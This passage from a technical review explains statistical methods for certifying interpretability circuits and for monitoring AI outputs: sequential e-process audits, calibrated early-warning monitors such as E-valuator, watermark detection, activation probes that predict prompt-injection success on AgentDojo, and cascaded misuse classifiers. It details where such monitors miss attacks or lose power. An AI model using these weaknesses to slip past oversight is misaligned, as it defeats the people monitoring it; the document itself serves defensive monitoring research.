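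As with database queries, a true score close to the target requires more samples. He and colleagues prove a lower limit on their number that applies to every valid test, including tests that choose their samples adaptively. If the outcomes are yes or no, the target is $\tau$, the true rate exceeds it by a small gap $\Delta$, and the permitted error is $\alpha$, a test that is sure to certify the claim eventually needs on average at least about

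$$\frac{2\,\tau(1-\tau)\ln(1/\alpha)}{\Delta^2}$$

samples. For a target of 90% and an error of 5%, that is about 5,400 samples for a gap of one percentage point and 21,600 for half a point.

Stopping times also vary a lot between runs near the target. The MNIST explanation with 128 units needed 4,725 samples in the table, but when Asiaee repeated the test five times, the median was 1,217 and the middle half of the runs took between 763 and 3,263. A single stopping time therefore poorly predicts how much computation the next audit will need.

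### Searching for failures while certifying

An auditor who oversamples interventions that seem likely to fail has to weight the scores to correct for the resulting bias. Asiaee drew 70% of the interventions from the declared population and directed the other 30% at suspicious units, so no weight could exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

Certifying the explanation with a score of 99% then took 131 samples instead of 64. In a separate series of runs, the median number of samples rose from 64 with no directed draws to 255 with 70% of the draws directed.

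Asiaee describes adaptive sampling as more useful for finding failures, but the evidence for this is weak. One test measured how many samples it took to show that an explanation with a score of about 55% falls below 70%. Random sampling needed a median of 88, a method that learned from earlier failures needed 118, and a fixed preference for units with large outgoing weights needed 201. The learning method won three of the five matched runs, so it was competitive but did not clearly save samples. In a certification test on a borderline explanation, the learning method needed a median of 3,800 samples, against 1,217 for random sampling.

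Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimated a new model's accuracy on a benchmark, using earlier models' results to predict which questions would be most informative. They similarly found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than their adaptive rules. They attribute this to wrong predictions and to concentrating the queries on a few questions, both of which slow the narrowing of the interval. An auditor should therefore compare any adaptive method with plain random sampling before relying on it to save computation.

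### Did the intervals contain the true value?

Asiaee tested the guarantee by repeating an MNIST audit 500 times in each of several settings. In the harshest setting, the auditor checked the interval after every ten samples and stopped once it excluded a value chosen in advance. The table shows how often the betting intervals contained the true value.

| Promised coverage | Random sampling | Adaptive sampling | Repeated checks, stopping at an exclusion |
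|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 100% | 96.6% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 93.0% |

Every setting met its coverage target. The lowest coverage, 93.0%, was for intervals designed for 90%. Hoeffding intervals always contained the true value because they were much wider than necessary.

Repeated checking still raised the share of misses at the 95% level from 0.2% to 3.4%, which is within the permitted 5%. The experiment is too small to confirm the 99% level by itself, since the 99.2% rate measured over 500 runs has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. It mainly shows that the software behaves as the theorem implies for one explanation of one small network.

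### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate applies to the declared score and interventions, and changing either can change the verdict. Under heavy swapping, Asiaee scored one simplified network at 67% when counting only the predicted digit and at 58% when comparing predicted probabilities. The two confidence intervals did not overlap, so the network would have met a 62% target on the first score and missed it on the second.

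A high score also doesn't show that the auditor has found the right circuit, because several different explanations can pass the same test. The 3-head and 13-head circuits both passed the 90% target, and the standard circuit for this task has 26 heads, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). An auditor who tries many circuits and reports the best one also needs to correct for the search. Asiaee suggests a Bonferroni correction as a simple option.

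*Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions of interpretability research, lists further gaps, including two assumptions behind activation patching. The first is that the circuit includes every route by which the model produces the behaviour. The second is that the copied activations do not switch on a route the model normally never uses. If they do, a circuit that plays no part in the behaviour can appear to restore it.

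Swapping tests have a similar weakness because they usually compare only the final outputs. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement on outputs does not establish that the intermediate steps match. Other kinds of certificate address different problems. *Certified Circuits* (2026), for example, guarantees that a discovery method returns the same circuit after a limited number of changes to its dataset, but that circuit can still be wrong.

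### Tests on larger models

He and colleagues ran live audits on seven language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were capital cities, multiple-choice questions and the sentences about Mary and John. The researchers first used a search to propose small sets of heads. They then registered claims such as "at most three heads are enough to change the answer on more than 90% of prompts", along with how many queries they expected each certificate to need.

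Each query used a fresh pair of prompts and two forward passes, and the audit stopped when the evidence reached 20. Of 223 claims, 220 passed, after 32 to 45,329 queries. All 220 also had success rates above the threshold on a separate sample. The other three claims did not pass within 200,000 queries because the leading sets of heads succeeded on about 98.04% to 98.10% of prompts, just above the 98% threshold for those claims.

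He and colleagues estimated each set's success rate in a pilot study, then simulated the audit to predict a range that should contain its cost 80% of the time. The range contained the actual cost for 89% of the certified claims, so the predictions were good enough for an auditor to drop a claim that would be too expensive before starting the live test.

The certificates also handle the choice among many circuits. The claim is that at least one set of heads works, so He and colleagues average the evidence over the candidates, as an operator can do with several probes. In tests on six GPT-2 models, multiplying the evidence required 5 to 143 times as many queries as averaging it, because multiplying also requires measuring all the candidates that don't matter. Evidence about a candidate counts only if it is collected after the search has picked out that candidate, so the data that made it look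 promising can't count twice.

The usual practice is to test all candidates on one batch of prompts and report the best score. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this practice confirmed it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The sequential certificates confirmed no false claims in 3,600 audits.

However, early stopping reduces only part of the total computation. The 220 certificates took about 335,000 queries, while the search and pilot studies took about 8 million interventions. Each intervention reused stored activations and processed only one token, so on prompts of about 15 tokens, the queries and interventions would take roughly equal computation. Showing that no smaller set of heads would work took another 2.3 million queries, because that requires evidence against every smaller set.

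He and colleagues used the same method to certify that refusals of harmful requests depend on a single direction in a model's activations, which brings the work closer to safety monitoring. But the largest model had only 7.6 billion parameters and ran with compressed weights, and the circuit tasks used short prompts with one-token answers. The statistical guarantee does not depend on model size, but it is less clear whether a search would find circuits this small for complex behaviour in the much larger models companies deploy.

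### Audits that hunt for a weak group

An average score can hide a serious weakness. Mean recovery can be 97% even when recovery is only 40% on a group that makes up 5% of the prompts. Zhou and colleagues designed their audits to find such groups, but they scored the outputs of AI systems rather than interventions on activations.

Their null hypothesis is that the system meets a target accuracy on every group of inputs above a minimum size (5% in the experiments). At each step, the auditor picks a suspicious group, labels a random member of it and bets that the system got it wrong. If no group is below the target, these bets are fair or unfavourable however the auditor chooses. The auditor therefore doesn't need the weights that Asiaee uses, but the result doesn't measure average accuracy.

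Passing a system is harder than failing it. The auditor has to set a search budget before starting a second test, in which the auditor bets that the groups under examination meet the target. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the budget runs out, a valid test's chance of correctly passing a system cannot exceed its permitted error rate. This is because the labels so far cannot rule out that the auditor will find a failing group with the remaining ones.

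The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions, with simulated answers that were much less accurate in chemistry than the 85% target. The automated auditor retrained a small set of neural networks after every label to predict where the system would fail. It could use up to 250 labels, and Zhou and colleagues repeated each audit 100 times.

The most powerful test learned the likely failure rate as it ran. It also divided its initial capital among bets with different starting times, because an adaptive auditor's early guesses are often poor and a single bet would lose most of its capital on them. An auditor who already knew the weak group needed only 15 to 25 labels.

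Auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a weakness. The guarantee allows this because it covers only what that auditor would find. When the system had no weak group, the better auditors needed more labels to pass it because they kept finding groups that looked worse than average.

The second experiment audited a system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances, such as housing problems, from hospital notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories. The system's output matched their labels 88% of the time overall, but accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% in individual categories, and 11 categories fell below the target of 83%. In 40 repeated audits, the auditor learned from the text alone to sample the weak categories more often. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

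How quickly an audit can fail a system also depends on the gap. Under the exact form of He and colleagues' limit, an auditor who sampled only the category with 58% accuracy would need about 17 labels on average to show that its accuracy was below 83%. For a category with 79% accuracy, the auditor would need about 560, more than the 400 labels the experiment allowed.

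## Experiments that raise an alarm while a model is still writing

A running monitor can't wait for labels as an auditor can, so it has to decide from scores alone whether to interrupt an answer. In the main experiments on this problem, the scores came from a verifier, a separate model that reads the output so far and estimates the probability that it is correct or harmless. A run is one complete output, such as a solution to a maths problem or an agent's series of tool calls. The monitor gets a new score after each step and can raise an alarm at any step. Scores within a run are strongly related, so the monitor can't just multiply the evidence from each step.

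*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) estimates a likelihood ratio from all the scores so far, whereas *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets a single threshold on the raw score.

### Learning a likelihood ratio from past runs

E-valuator requires a calibration set of finished runs, each labelled as successful or failing according to its final answer. The procedure has five steps:

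1. Score every step of every run with the verifier, and split the runs at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to train a separate classifier for each step number. The classifier for step 3, for example, takes the first three scores and estimates the probability $\hat g_3$ that the run will succeed.
3. Convert each estimate into a likelihood ratio, where $\hat\pi$ is the share of successful runs in the first half:

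$$\hat M_t=\frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t}\times\frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}$$

4. Compute this ratio at every step of the successful runs in the second half, and use the results to choose a threshold $c$.
5. During a new run, update the ratio after each step and raise an alarm if it exceeds $c$.

Suppose 60% of the runs in the first half succeeded, and the classifier gives a new run a 20% chance of success. The ratio is then (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6, which means the scores so far are about six times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

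Each classifier uses all the scores so far jointly, which accounts for the dependence between steps. If the ratio were exact, it would be an e-process for the null hypothesis that the run will succeed, and Ville's inequality would allow a threshold of $1/\alpha$ without further calibration.

An estimated ratio has no such guarantee, because its expected value on successful runs can exceed 1. Suppose a low first score occurs in 10% of successful runs and 50% of failing ones. The true ratio is 5 for a low score and about 0.56 for a high one, so its expected value on successful runs is exactly 1. But if the first half contains only 50 successful runs, the chance that three or fewer of them have a low first score is 25%. If three do, the estimated ratio for a low score rises to 0.5/0.06, or about 8.3, and the expected value rises to about 1.31. The bets then favour the sceptic, as they did when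 the assumed flag rate was too low.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the estimated ratio with a variant of the $1/\alpha$ threshold that is slightly easier to cross at the last step. On four of their six datasets, the false alarm rate exceeded the target in at least some settings.

Even if the verifier's probabilities were accurate, stopping every run whose estimated chance of success is below 1% would not guarantee a 1% false alarm rate. Suppose 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% have a 50% chance. The two groups then contain about the same number of runs that would succeed. The rule stops every run in the first group, so it stops about half of the runs that would succeed, which is a false alarm rate of about 50%.

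### Calibrating on the highest value in each run

E-valuator restores control of false alarms by calibrating on whole runs. A monitor raises an alarm during a run if and only if the run's highest value exceeds the threshold, so the calibration uses only the maximum value from each safe run. These maxima are independent if the runs are, even when the steps within a run depend strongly on each other. A threshold that few of the maxima exceed will produce few false alarms on new runs of the same kind.

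This works for any score, including an inaccurate likelihood ratio, as long as the designer fixes the scoring method before looking at the runs used to set the threshold. A poor score reduces the monitor's power but doesn't raise its false alarm rate above the target.

The calibration set may happen to contain unusually calm runs, which would make the threshold too low. E-valuator allows for this by sorting the $n$ maxima from lowest to highest and using the $k$-th, where $k$ is the smallest number that satisfies

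$$\Pr\bigl(\text{Binomial}(n,\,1-\alpha)\ge k\bigr)\le\delta$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set, the false alarm rate is then at most $\alpha$.

If $n$ is too small, even the highest maximum may be too low a threshold. The chance that all $n$ maxima fall below the level that 1% of safe runs exceed is $0.99^n$. This drops below 5% at $n$ = 299, by the same calculation as for certifying that a harmful-behaviour rate is below 1%. In general, the minimum $n$ is $\ln\delta/\ln(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is 1% and $\delta$ is 5% in this example. The table also shows the minimum $n$ for a weaker guarantee, which limits the false alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets.

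| Target false alarm rate | Safe runs needed for 95% confidence | Safe runs needed for the average guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

With fewer than 299 safe runs, E-valuator sets the threshold to infinity, so it never raises an alarm. With 299, the threshold is the highest value in any safe run, so one odd run can determine it. The false alarm rate then averages 0.33%, a third of what the operator allowed, and the monitor loses power. With 3,000 safe runs, the threshold can be the 21st-largest of the runs' highest values, and the false alarm rate averages 0.7%.

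Sadhuka and colleagues used a stricter version in their experiments, setting $\alpha$ to 90% of the target and $\delta$ to the remaining 10%. This keeps the overall false alarm rate within the target, even counting unlucky calibration sets. A 1% target then requires at least 765 successful runs in the second half alone.

Another option is to give each step its own threshold and split the permitted error among the steps. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies image generators that refine a picture over many steps, proves that both methods control the false alarm rate. But splitting the error takes far more data. With 100 steps and a 1% target, each step is allowed 0.01%, which requires at least 9,999 safe runs even for the average guarantee, compared with 99 for the run maximum.

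A threshold calibrated on the maximum is not anytime-valid, because it depends on how long the calibration runs lasted. Longer runs have more chances to reach a high value, which may partly explain why the running probe of Kramár and colleagues, with a threshold set on short text, raised so many false alarms on very long prompts. The guarantee also fails if live traffic changes in other ways.

### A single threshold on the raw score

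The monitor of Schirmer and colleagues needs no classifiers. Its score is the verifier's probability that the output is safe, so a low score is suspicious. The procedure is:

1. Score every step of $n$ safe calibration runs and record the lowest score in each run.
2. For each candidate threshold $\lambda$, count the runs whose lowest score is below it. These are the false alarms that the threshold would have caused.
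3. Choose the largest $\lambda$ that keeps the false alarm rate within the target $\epsilon$.
4. During a new run, raise an alarm at the first score below $\lambda$.

The third step has two versions. The average guarantee requires $(k+1)/(n+1)\le\epsilon$, where $k$ is the number of false alarms in $n$ safe runs. With 999 safe runs and a 1% target, the threshold may cause at most nine false alarms. The stricter version requires an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate to be below $\epsilon$.

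The lowest safety score is the run maximum with its sign reversed, so both designs calibrate in essentially the same way, except that E-valuator first combines the scores into a ratio. Sadhuka and colleagues also used a calibrated threshold on the raw score as one of their baselines. Both groups therefore compared the two designs, but they reached different conclusions.

A single threshold can limit missed detections instead of false alarms. The operator calibrates it on unsafe runs and chooses the smallest $\lambda$ that catches enough of them. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, this kept the missed detection rate within its target, but strict targets caused many false alarms. E-valuator could also limit missed detections by swapping its two hypotheses, but crossing the threshold would then clear a run instead of raising an alarm.

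### How much computation E-valuator saved

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of maths problems and three sets of general, medical and exam questions. Two tool-using agents, Aviary and OctoTools, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4 produced the runs. For the agents, the verifier was Claude Haiku 3.5, which estimated the chance of success after each tool call. For Claude Sonnet 4, the verifier was a model trained to grade steps of mathematical reasoning. None of the verifiers was very good, as they scored a random successful run above a random failing one 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset, where guessing would give 50%.

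The researchers used 20% of each dataset for calibration and repeated the tests on 50 random splits. E-valuator met its false alarm target on all six datasets. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with a target of 40%.

| Monitor | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score, stop below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, uncalibrated threshold | 41% | 84% |
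| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw verifier score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The last row may understate the single threshold's performance, because that threshold produced less than a third of the permitted false alarms. This is probably because language models tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability. Many runs then share the same lowest score, so moving the threshold past that score adds many false alarms at once. E-valuator combines several scores, so its ratio takes many more values and its threshold can come closer to the target.

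Sadhuka and colleagues report in their introduction that E-valuator recovered up to 90% of an agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens on one dataset. The detailed result for MATH, a collection of competition problems, is slightly weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 57% of the problems without a monitor, using about 382,000 tokens. With E-valuator it solved 49%, which is 86% of the original number, using 84% of the tokens.

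An operator who skipped a random 16% of the problems would also use about 84% of the tokens and would keep about 84% of the correct answers, so on MATH the monitor was only two percentage points better than random skipping. Keeping 90% of the accuracy for 80% of the tokens is a ten-point advantage. The other monitors stopped runs so late on MATH that they needed over 98% of the tokens to recover a similar share of the accuracy, which is worse than random skipping.

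The token count leaves out the other benefit of stopping a failing run, which is that the user doesn't receive a wrong answer.

### The two designs head to head

Schirmer and colleagues gave both designs the same scores and calibration sets. They also tested E-valuator with the uncalibrated $1/\alpha$ threshold. For the maths problems, they used Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of them, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which solved 26%. A verifier with 7 billion parameters scored each step.

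The experiments used two datasets of harmful output. Anthropic's Red Teaming data contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, and Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored each turn. FineHarm contains single answers, and a small model trained on similar examples scored them token by token.

| Test | False alarm target | Higher power, calibrated monitors | Earlier alarms |
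|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Claude Haiku 4.5 | all monitors met it | about equal | single threshold |
| Maths, Mistral-7B | uncalibrated e-process broke it at 5% and 10% | about equal | single threshold |
| Red Teaming | all monitors met it | E-valuator | single threshold |
| FineHarm | all monitors met it | single threshold | single threshold |

The uncalibrated e-process had the highest power on the maths problems at strict false alarm targets, but on Mistral it achieved this by exceeding those targets. It may have failed on Mistral because that model produced so few correct solutions from which to learn what safe scores look like. Collecting 299 correct solutions would take about 1,150 runs of Mistral but only about 330 of Claude Haiku.

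On the maths problems, the single thresholds raised their correct alarms about halfway through the solution, much earlier than E-valuator did. Sadhuka and colleagues had found that E-valuator was faster on all but one of their datasets. On HotpotQA, for example, it took an average of 3.2 steps to stop a failing run, compared with 4.3 for the calibrated raw score.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each group measured delay. Schirmer and colleagues averaged delay only over the failing runs that a monitor caught, which can penalise a monitor for catching more. Suppose one monitor stops five of ten failing runs at step 3 of 10, for an average delay of 30%. A second monitor stops the same five at step 3 and another three at step 9. Its average delay is 52.5%, even though it catches three more failures and is just as fast on the other five.

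This cannot explain the whole difference, because the calibrated monitors had similar power on the maths problems. The verifiers also differed. When a verifier detects a mistake immediately, the raw score falls below a threshold, while a ratio may need several low scores before it is large enough to raise an alarm. A single score from a weak verifier is less informative, so combining several helps more.

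E-valuator is most useful when the pattern of scores matters. Suppose safe runs often drop to 0.2 for one step and then recover, while failing runs stay at 0.4 throughout. A single threshold low enough to avoid flagging the brief drops would never flag the failing runs, but E-valuator's ratio could, because it uses the whole sequence of scores. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold ignores such patterns.

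The single threshold works better when the verifier is accurate and one sentence can cause harm. It is also easier to set up for rare misuse, because it can be calibrated on safe runs alone, while E-valuator needs both safe and unsafe examples at each step. Monitoring every token would make E-valuator even harder to set up, since a 1,000-token answer would need 1,000 classifiers.

Both papers give detailed results only for false alarm targets of 5% or more. That may be acceptable for saving computation on maths problems, but a misuse monitor on ordinary traffic needs a rate of about 1% or lower. At that level, the monitors would have less power and need larger calibration sets.

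### Watermarks, where no calibration is necessary

The uncalibrated e-process failed because nobody knows the exact distribution of verifier scores on safe runs, whereas in watermark detection the designer knows the distribution in advance. With the Gumbel-max watermark, a secret key produces a random number between 0 and 1 for every token the model could write next. The model favours tokens with high numbers, without changing any token's overall probability. A detector with the key looks up the number $Y_t$ of the token that appeared. In a text without the watermark, every value of $Y_t$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, whatever the topic or the author.

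Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*, turn this into a particularly simple test. Starting from 1, the detector updates its evidence after each token:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}\times(1-\lambda)\,(1-Y_t)^{-\lambda}$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.5, a token with the number 0.99 multiplies the evidence by 5, and a token with the number 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.71. The expected factor on unwatermarked text is exactly 1, so the $1/\alpha$ threshold is valid without calibration runs. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% only requires raising the threshold from 100 to 1,000. The detector can also adjust $\lambda$ using the numbers of earlier tokens.

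In experiments with two small language models, Luo and colleagues checked several watermark detectors repeatedly as the text grew. The e-processes kept the false alarm rate below the 5% target, while tests designed for a fixed length went far above it. Su and colleagues found the same. Some fixed-length tests missed fewer watermarks, but the e-process Su and colleagues recommend had roughly comparable, and occasionally higher, power.

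The amount of evidence a token provides depends on how much freedom the model had in choosing it, and a token the model was certain to write provides none. Su and colleagues prove that the logarithm of the evidence cannot grow faster on average than the entropy of the model's choice, a measure of its unpredictability. If two tokens are equally likely, that limit is 0.69 per token. With the numbers $Y_t$, the logarithm grows by about 0.19 per token, so the evidence takes about 24 such tokens to reach a threshold of 100.

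A safety monitor without calibration would need some other assumption about safe runs. For example, *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses a null hypothesis that restricts the average of each increment of evidence, given the past. The false alarm guarantee then covers only runs that satisfy this restriction.

### How much depends on the signal

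The choice of signal affected power more than the choice between the two designs. On FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained for exactly this task, the monitors caught nearly all harmful answers. With Llama Guard on the Red Teaming data, power stayed below 0.8.

Verifiers also add computation, because a second model has to run a forward pass at every step. Schirmer and colleagues therefore tried using the probabilities that Mistral assigned to the tokens it wrote, which are available without extra computation. They scored each step of a maths solution by its least probable token, on the theory that an uncertain model is more likely to be wrong. With a false alarm target of about 30%, these monitors had a power of around 0.5, compared with over 0.9 for the verifier. Flagging 30% of runs at random would give a power of 0.3, so the token probabilities achieved only about a third of the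 possible improvement over chance.

An activation probe takes almost as little compute as token probabilities but, like a verifier, needs training on labelled examples. Its power could therefore be close to either of these results, but neither group tested a probe.

### Running monitors on activation probes

No published experiment appears to run an e-process on the scores of an activation probe. The closest experiments calibrate the highest probe score in each run.

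In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from reasoning at length about questions that don't give enough information to answer. They trained a linear probe to recognise such questions from a model's activations and checked its score every 250 tokens. They set the threshold using the highest score from each run on answerable school maths problems. A false alarm here means stopping the model on an answerable question. The table shows the results for two models with 14 billion parameters, on two test sets similar to those maths problems and two that differ more.

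| Monitor and model | False alarms, similar questions | False alarms, different questions | Power, different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, DeepSeek | 3–4% | 31% | 88–98% |
| Probe, Qwen3 | 3–6% | 40–41% | 94–95% |
| Keywords, DeepSeek | 3–9% | 3–4% | 76–79% |
| Keywords, Qwen3 | 4–7% | 6% | 83–86% |

The keyword monitor was calibrated the same way, but its score was how often phrases such as "impossible to determine" appeared in the model's reasoning. Its false alarm rate stayed low on the different questions, so the calibration method alone does not explain the probe's failure. Xie and colleagues suggest that the probe had learned features that happened to separate the two kinds of question in its training data but meant something else elsewhere. A simpler probe, restricted to a single direction in the activations, lowered the false alarm rate on the different questions to between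 2% and 19%.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined a case closer to security monitoring, the AgentDojo benchmark, in which attackers hide instructions in data that an agent reads. A probe read the agent's activations just after it received the hidden instructions and predicted whether it would carry them out. Gao let the agent attempt each task ten times and calibrated the highest score over the safe attempts, reasoning that an operator cares about false alarms per task.

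At a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test tasks (18.7%) and caught 20 of the 38 tasks that contained a successful attack. Bad luck in calibration is unlikely to explain the excess, because the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2% if the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution. At a target of 5%, the probe raised no false alarms but caught only two of the 38 attacks.

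A second probe averaged the activations over the whole request. It scored a random unsafe attempt higher than a random safe one 92% of the time, but at the 5% target it caught none of the 38. This kind of average comparison is the usual measure of a probe's quality, but it is a poor guide to performance at a strict threshold. In another test, of a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent groups of safe runs for calibration. Even a 10% target requires 29, so the monitor had no valid threshold and could not raise an alarm.

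*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a similar monitor for robots, calibrating a probe on the highest score in each successful run. Some of the methods it compares against use a threshold that changes over time with the average score in successful runs. A language-model monitor could use such a threshold if scores for safe answers normally rise or fall as the answer gets longer.

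## Experiments that spend more computation only on unclear cases

A cascade saves computation by running a large classifier, such as a second language model, only on requests that a small one, such as a probe, leaves unclear. It applies early stopping within a single decision: like Wald's test, it stops at an upper or lower boundary, but between them it runs a larger classifier instead of taking more records. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to Paul Viola and Michael Jones's 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected most of the negative examples.

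### The cost of a cascade

Let $c_1$ be the cost of the cheap check, $c_2$ the cost of the expensive one, and $f$ the share of requests that the cheap check passes on. The average cost per request is

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

In the Anthropic study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) count only harmless requests in $f$ because they assume misuse is too small a part of real traffic to affect the total.

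Suppose, as in their illustrative figures, that answering a request takes 100 units of computation, running a probe takes 0.1 and running a separate classifier takes 25. If the probe sends 8% of requests to the classifier, the cascade uses an average of 0.1 + 0.08 × 25 = 2.1 units per request, about a twelfth of what running the classifier on every request would use. The classifier accounts for 2 of those 2.1 units, so halving the share of requests sent to it would save 1 unit, while a more efficient probe could save at most 0.1. If a small language model that takes 9 units replaced the probe and sent on the same share, the cascade would use 11 units.

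Adding a cheap check saves money if the share of requests it settles is larger than $c_1/c_2$. In this example, the probe has to settle only 0.4% of requests, but the small language model has to settle 36%. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that this share can fall as traffic changes, until a stage that used to save money increases the total cost. This is easy to overlook in a longer cascade. If three checks cost 1, 2 and 100 units, and the first settles nothing while the second settles 99% of requests, the average cost is 1 + 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 4 units. That is a 25th of the cost of using the largest check alone, but removing the first check would reduce it to 3.

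### Reusing the activations of the served model

Cunningham and colleagues trained detectors for prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The test set included 2,500 prompts that human testers had used to get harmful answers from a model. The researchers compared the power of probes on a large model's activations with that of separate classifiers of several sizes, at false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

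| Detector | Illustrative cost, % of the large model | Closest separate classifiers, by cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, activations averaged over the prompt | 0.1 | worse than the smallest, at 0.6% |
| Probe, highest running average of token scores | 0.1 | between those at 2% and 9% |
| Large model with its last layer retrained | 4.25 | about equal to the one at 25% |

The running-average probe at least matched a classifier 2% the size of the large model. The whole-prompt average did worse because a dangerous passage may be a tiny part of a long prompt. The actual amount of computation depends on model details that Anthropic keeps confidential.

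The researchers then built cascades with these detectors as the first stage and a classifier as large as the served model as the second. With either the running-average probe or the retrained layer, the cascade used less than a tenth of the computation of the large classifier alone, with no significant loss in detection. According to the formula for total computation, staying below a tenth requires the probe to pass on at most 9.9% of harmless prompts, and the retrained layer at most 5.75%. When the limit was below 5% of the large classifier's computation, the probe was the better first stage because the retrained layer would use most of the allowed computation by itself.

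Some of the cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. They had a single threshold, so the first detector, which uses less computation, could clear a prompt but never raise an alarm. Because both detectors must flag a prompt to trigger an alarm, adding the first one can only lower both the false alarm rate and the power. Cunningham and colleagues think these cascades did better because the two detectors made different mistakes, so the first one removed many more false alarms than correct ones.

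### Passing on the middle of the ranking

McKenzie and colleagues built their cascade to find high-stakes conversations. They counted arithmetic operations to estimate that a language model uses about a million times as much computation as a probe. A probe on Llama 3.3 70B needs about 16,000 operations per token, and a separate language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion. The ratio is about 120,000 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 8.5 million for one with 70 billion. None of these figures includes the computation needed to produce the activations.

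Their cascade ranks a batch of conversations by probe score, sends a chosen percentage around the median to a language model, and averages the two scores. They measured how often a random high-stakes conversation scored above a random low-stakes one. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did as well when it scored only the middle 40% as when it scored every conversation, which cuts computation by a factor of 2.5. Other combinations cut it by a factor of two to three.

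Some language models improved the cascade even though they did worse than the probe on their own, but a prompted model with 1 billion parameters made it much worse. The probe did not improve the accuracy of the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama 70B, but the cascade came close to that monitor's performance with a fraction of the computation.

McKenzie and colleagues used the median because the probe's probabilities were unreliable. This works in their test sets because half the conversations are high-stakes, so the dividing line is near the middle of the ranking. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the middle 40% would be almost entirely ordinary requests, and the doubtful ones would be near the top. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend the median rule for deployment.

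### A linear probe with optional extra terms

A cascade can also consist entirely of probes. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, developed truncated polynomial classifiers, which start as a linear probe and add more complex terms when the result is unclear. With $n$ terms, the score is

$$s_n = w_0 + w^\top z + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{k,r}\,\bigl(u_{k,r}^\top z\bigr)^k$$

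where $z$ contains the activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the prompt, and training sets all the other symbols.

The first term, the part before the sums, is an ordinary linear probe, in which each unit's influence on the score does not depend on the other units. The second term ($k=2$) contains products of pairs of activations, so a unit can be evidence of harm when combined with one unit and of harmlessness when combined with another. Oldfield and colleagues found such a unit in Gemma 3 27B using a prompt about building a nuclear bomb. The third term multiplies activations in threes, and so on up to the fifth.

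Gemma has 5,376 activations per layer, so weighting every pair separately would take 29 million parameters, and weighting every triple would take 155 billion. The formula avoids this by measuring the activations along only 64 learned directions $u_{k,r}$ and raising each result to the power $k$. Each extra term has 344,128 parameters, 64 times as many as the linear probe.

Oldfield and colleagues train the linear probe first and freeze it, then train the second term to improve on it, and add each later term the same way. Stopping after any term therefore leaves a usable classifier. When they trained only the full sum, the shorter versions were unreliable.

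After each term, the monitor converts the score into a probability of harm, $p_n = 1/(1+e^{-s_n})$, and continues only if this probability lies between $\tau$ and $1-\tau$. With $\tau$ = 0.1, the monitor immediately clears a prompt if the linear probe gives a probability of 3%, and raises an alarm if it gives 97%. A prompt at 40% goes on to the second term, and if that raises the probability to 93%, the monitor stops. After the fifth term, it stops and uses the current probability.

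### How much the extra terms helped

Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to get past safety filters. They trained it on most of the collection's 87,000 training prompts and tested it on about 1,700 others. The table gives F1 scores, which combine power with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Model | Linear probe | All five terms | Gain |
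|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03% | 88.86% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53% | 85.57% | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.70% | 88.05% | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24% | 84.48% | 1.24 |

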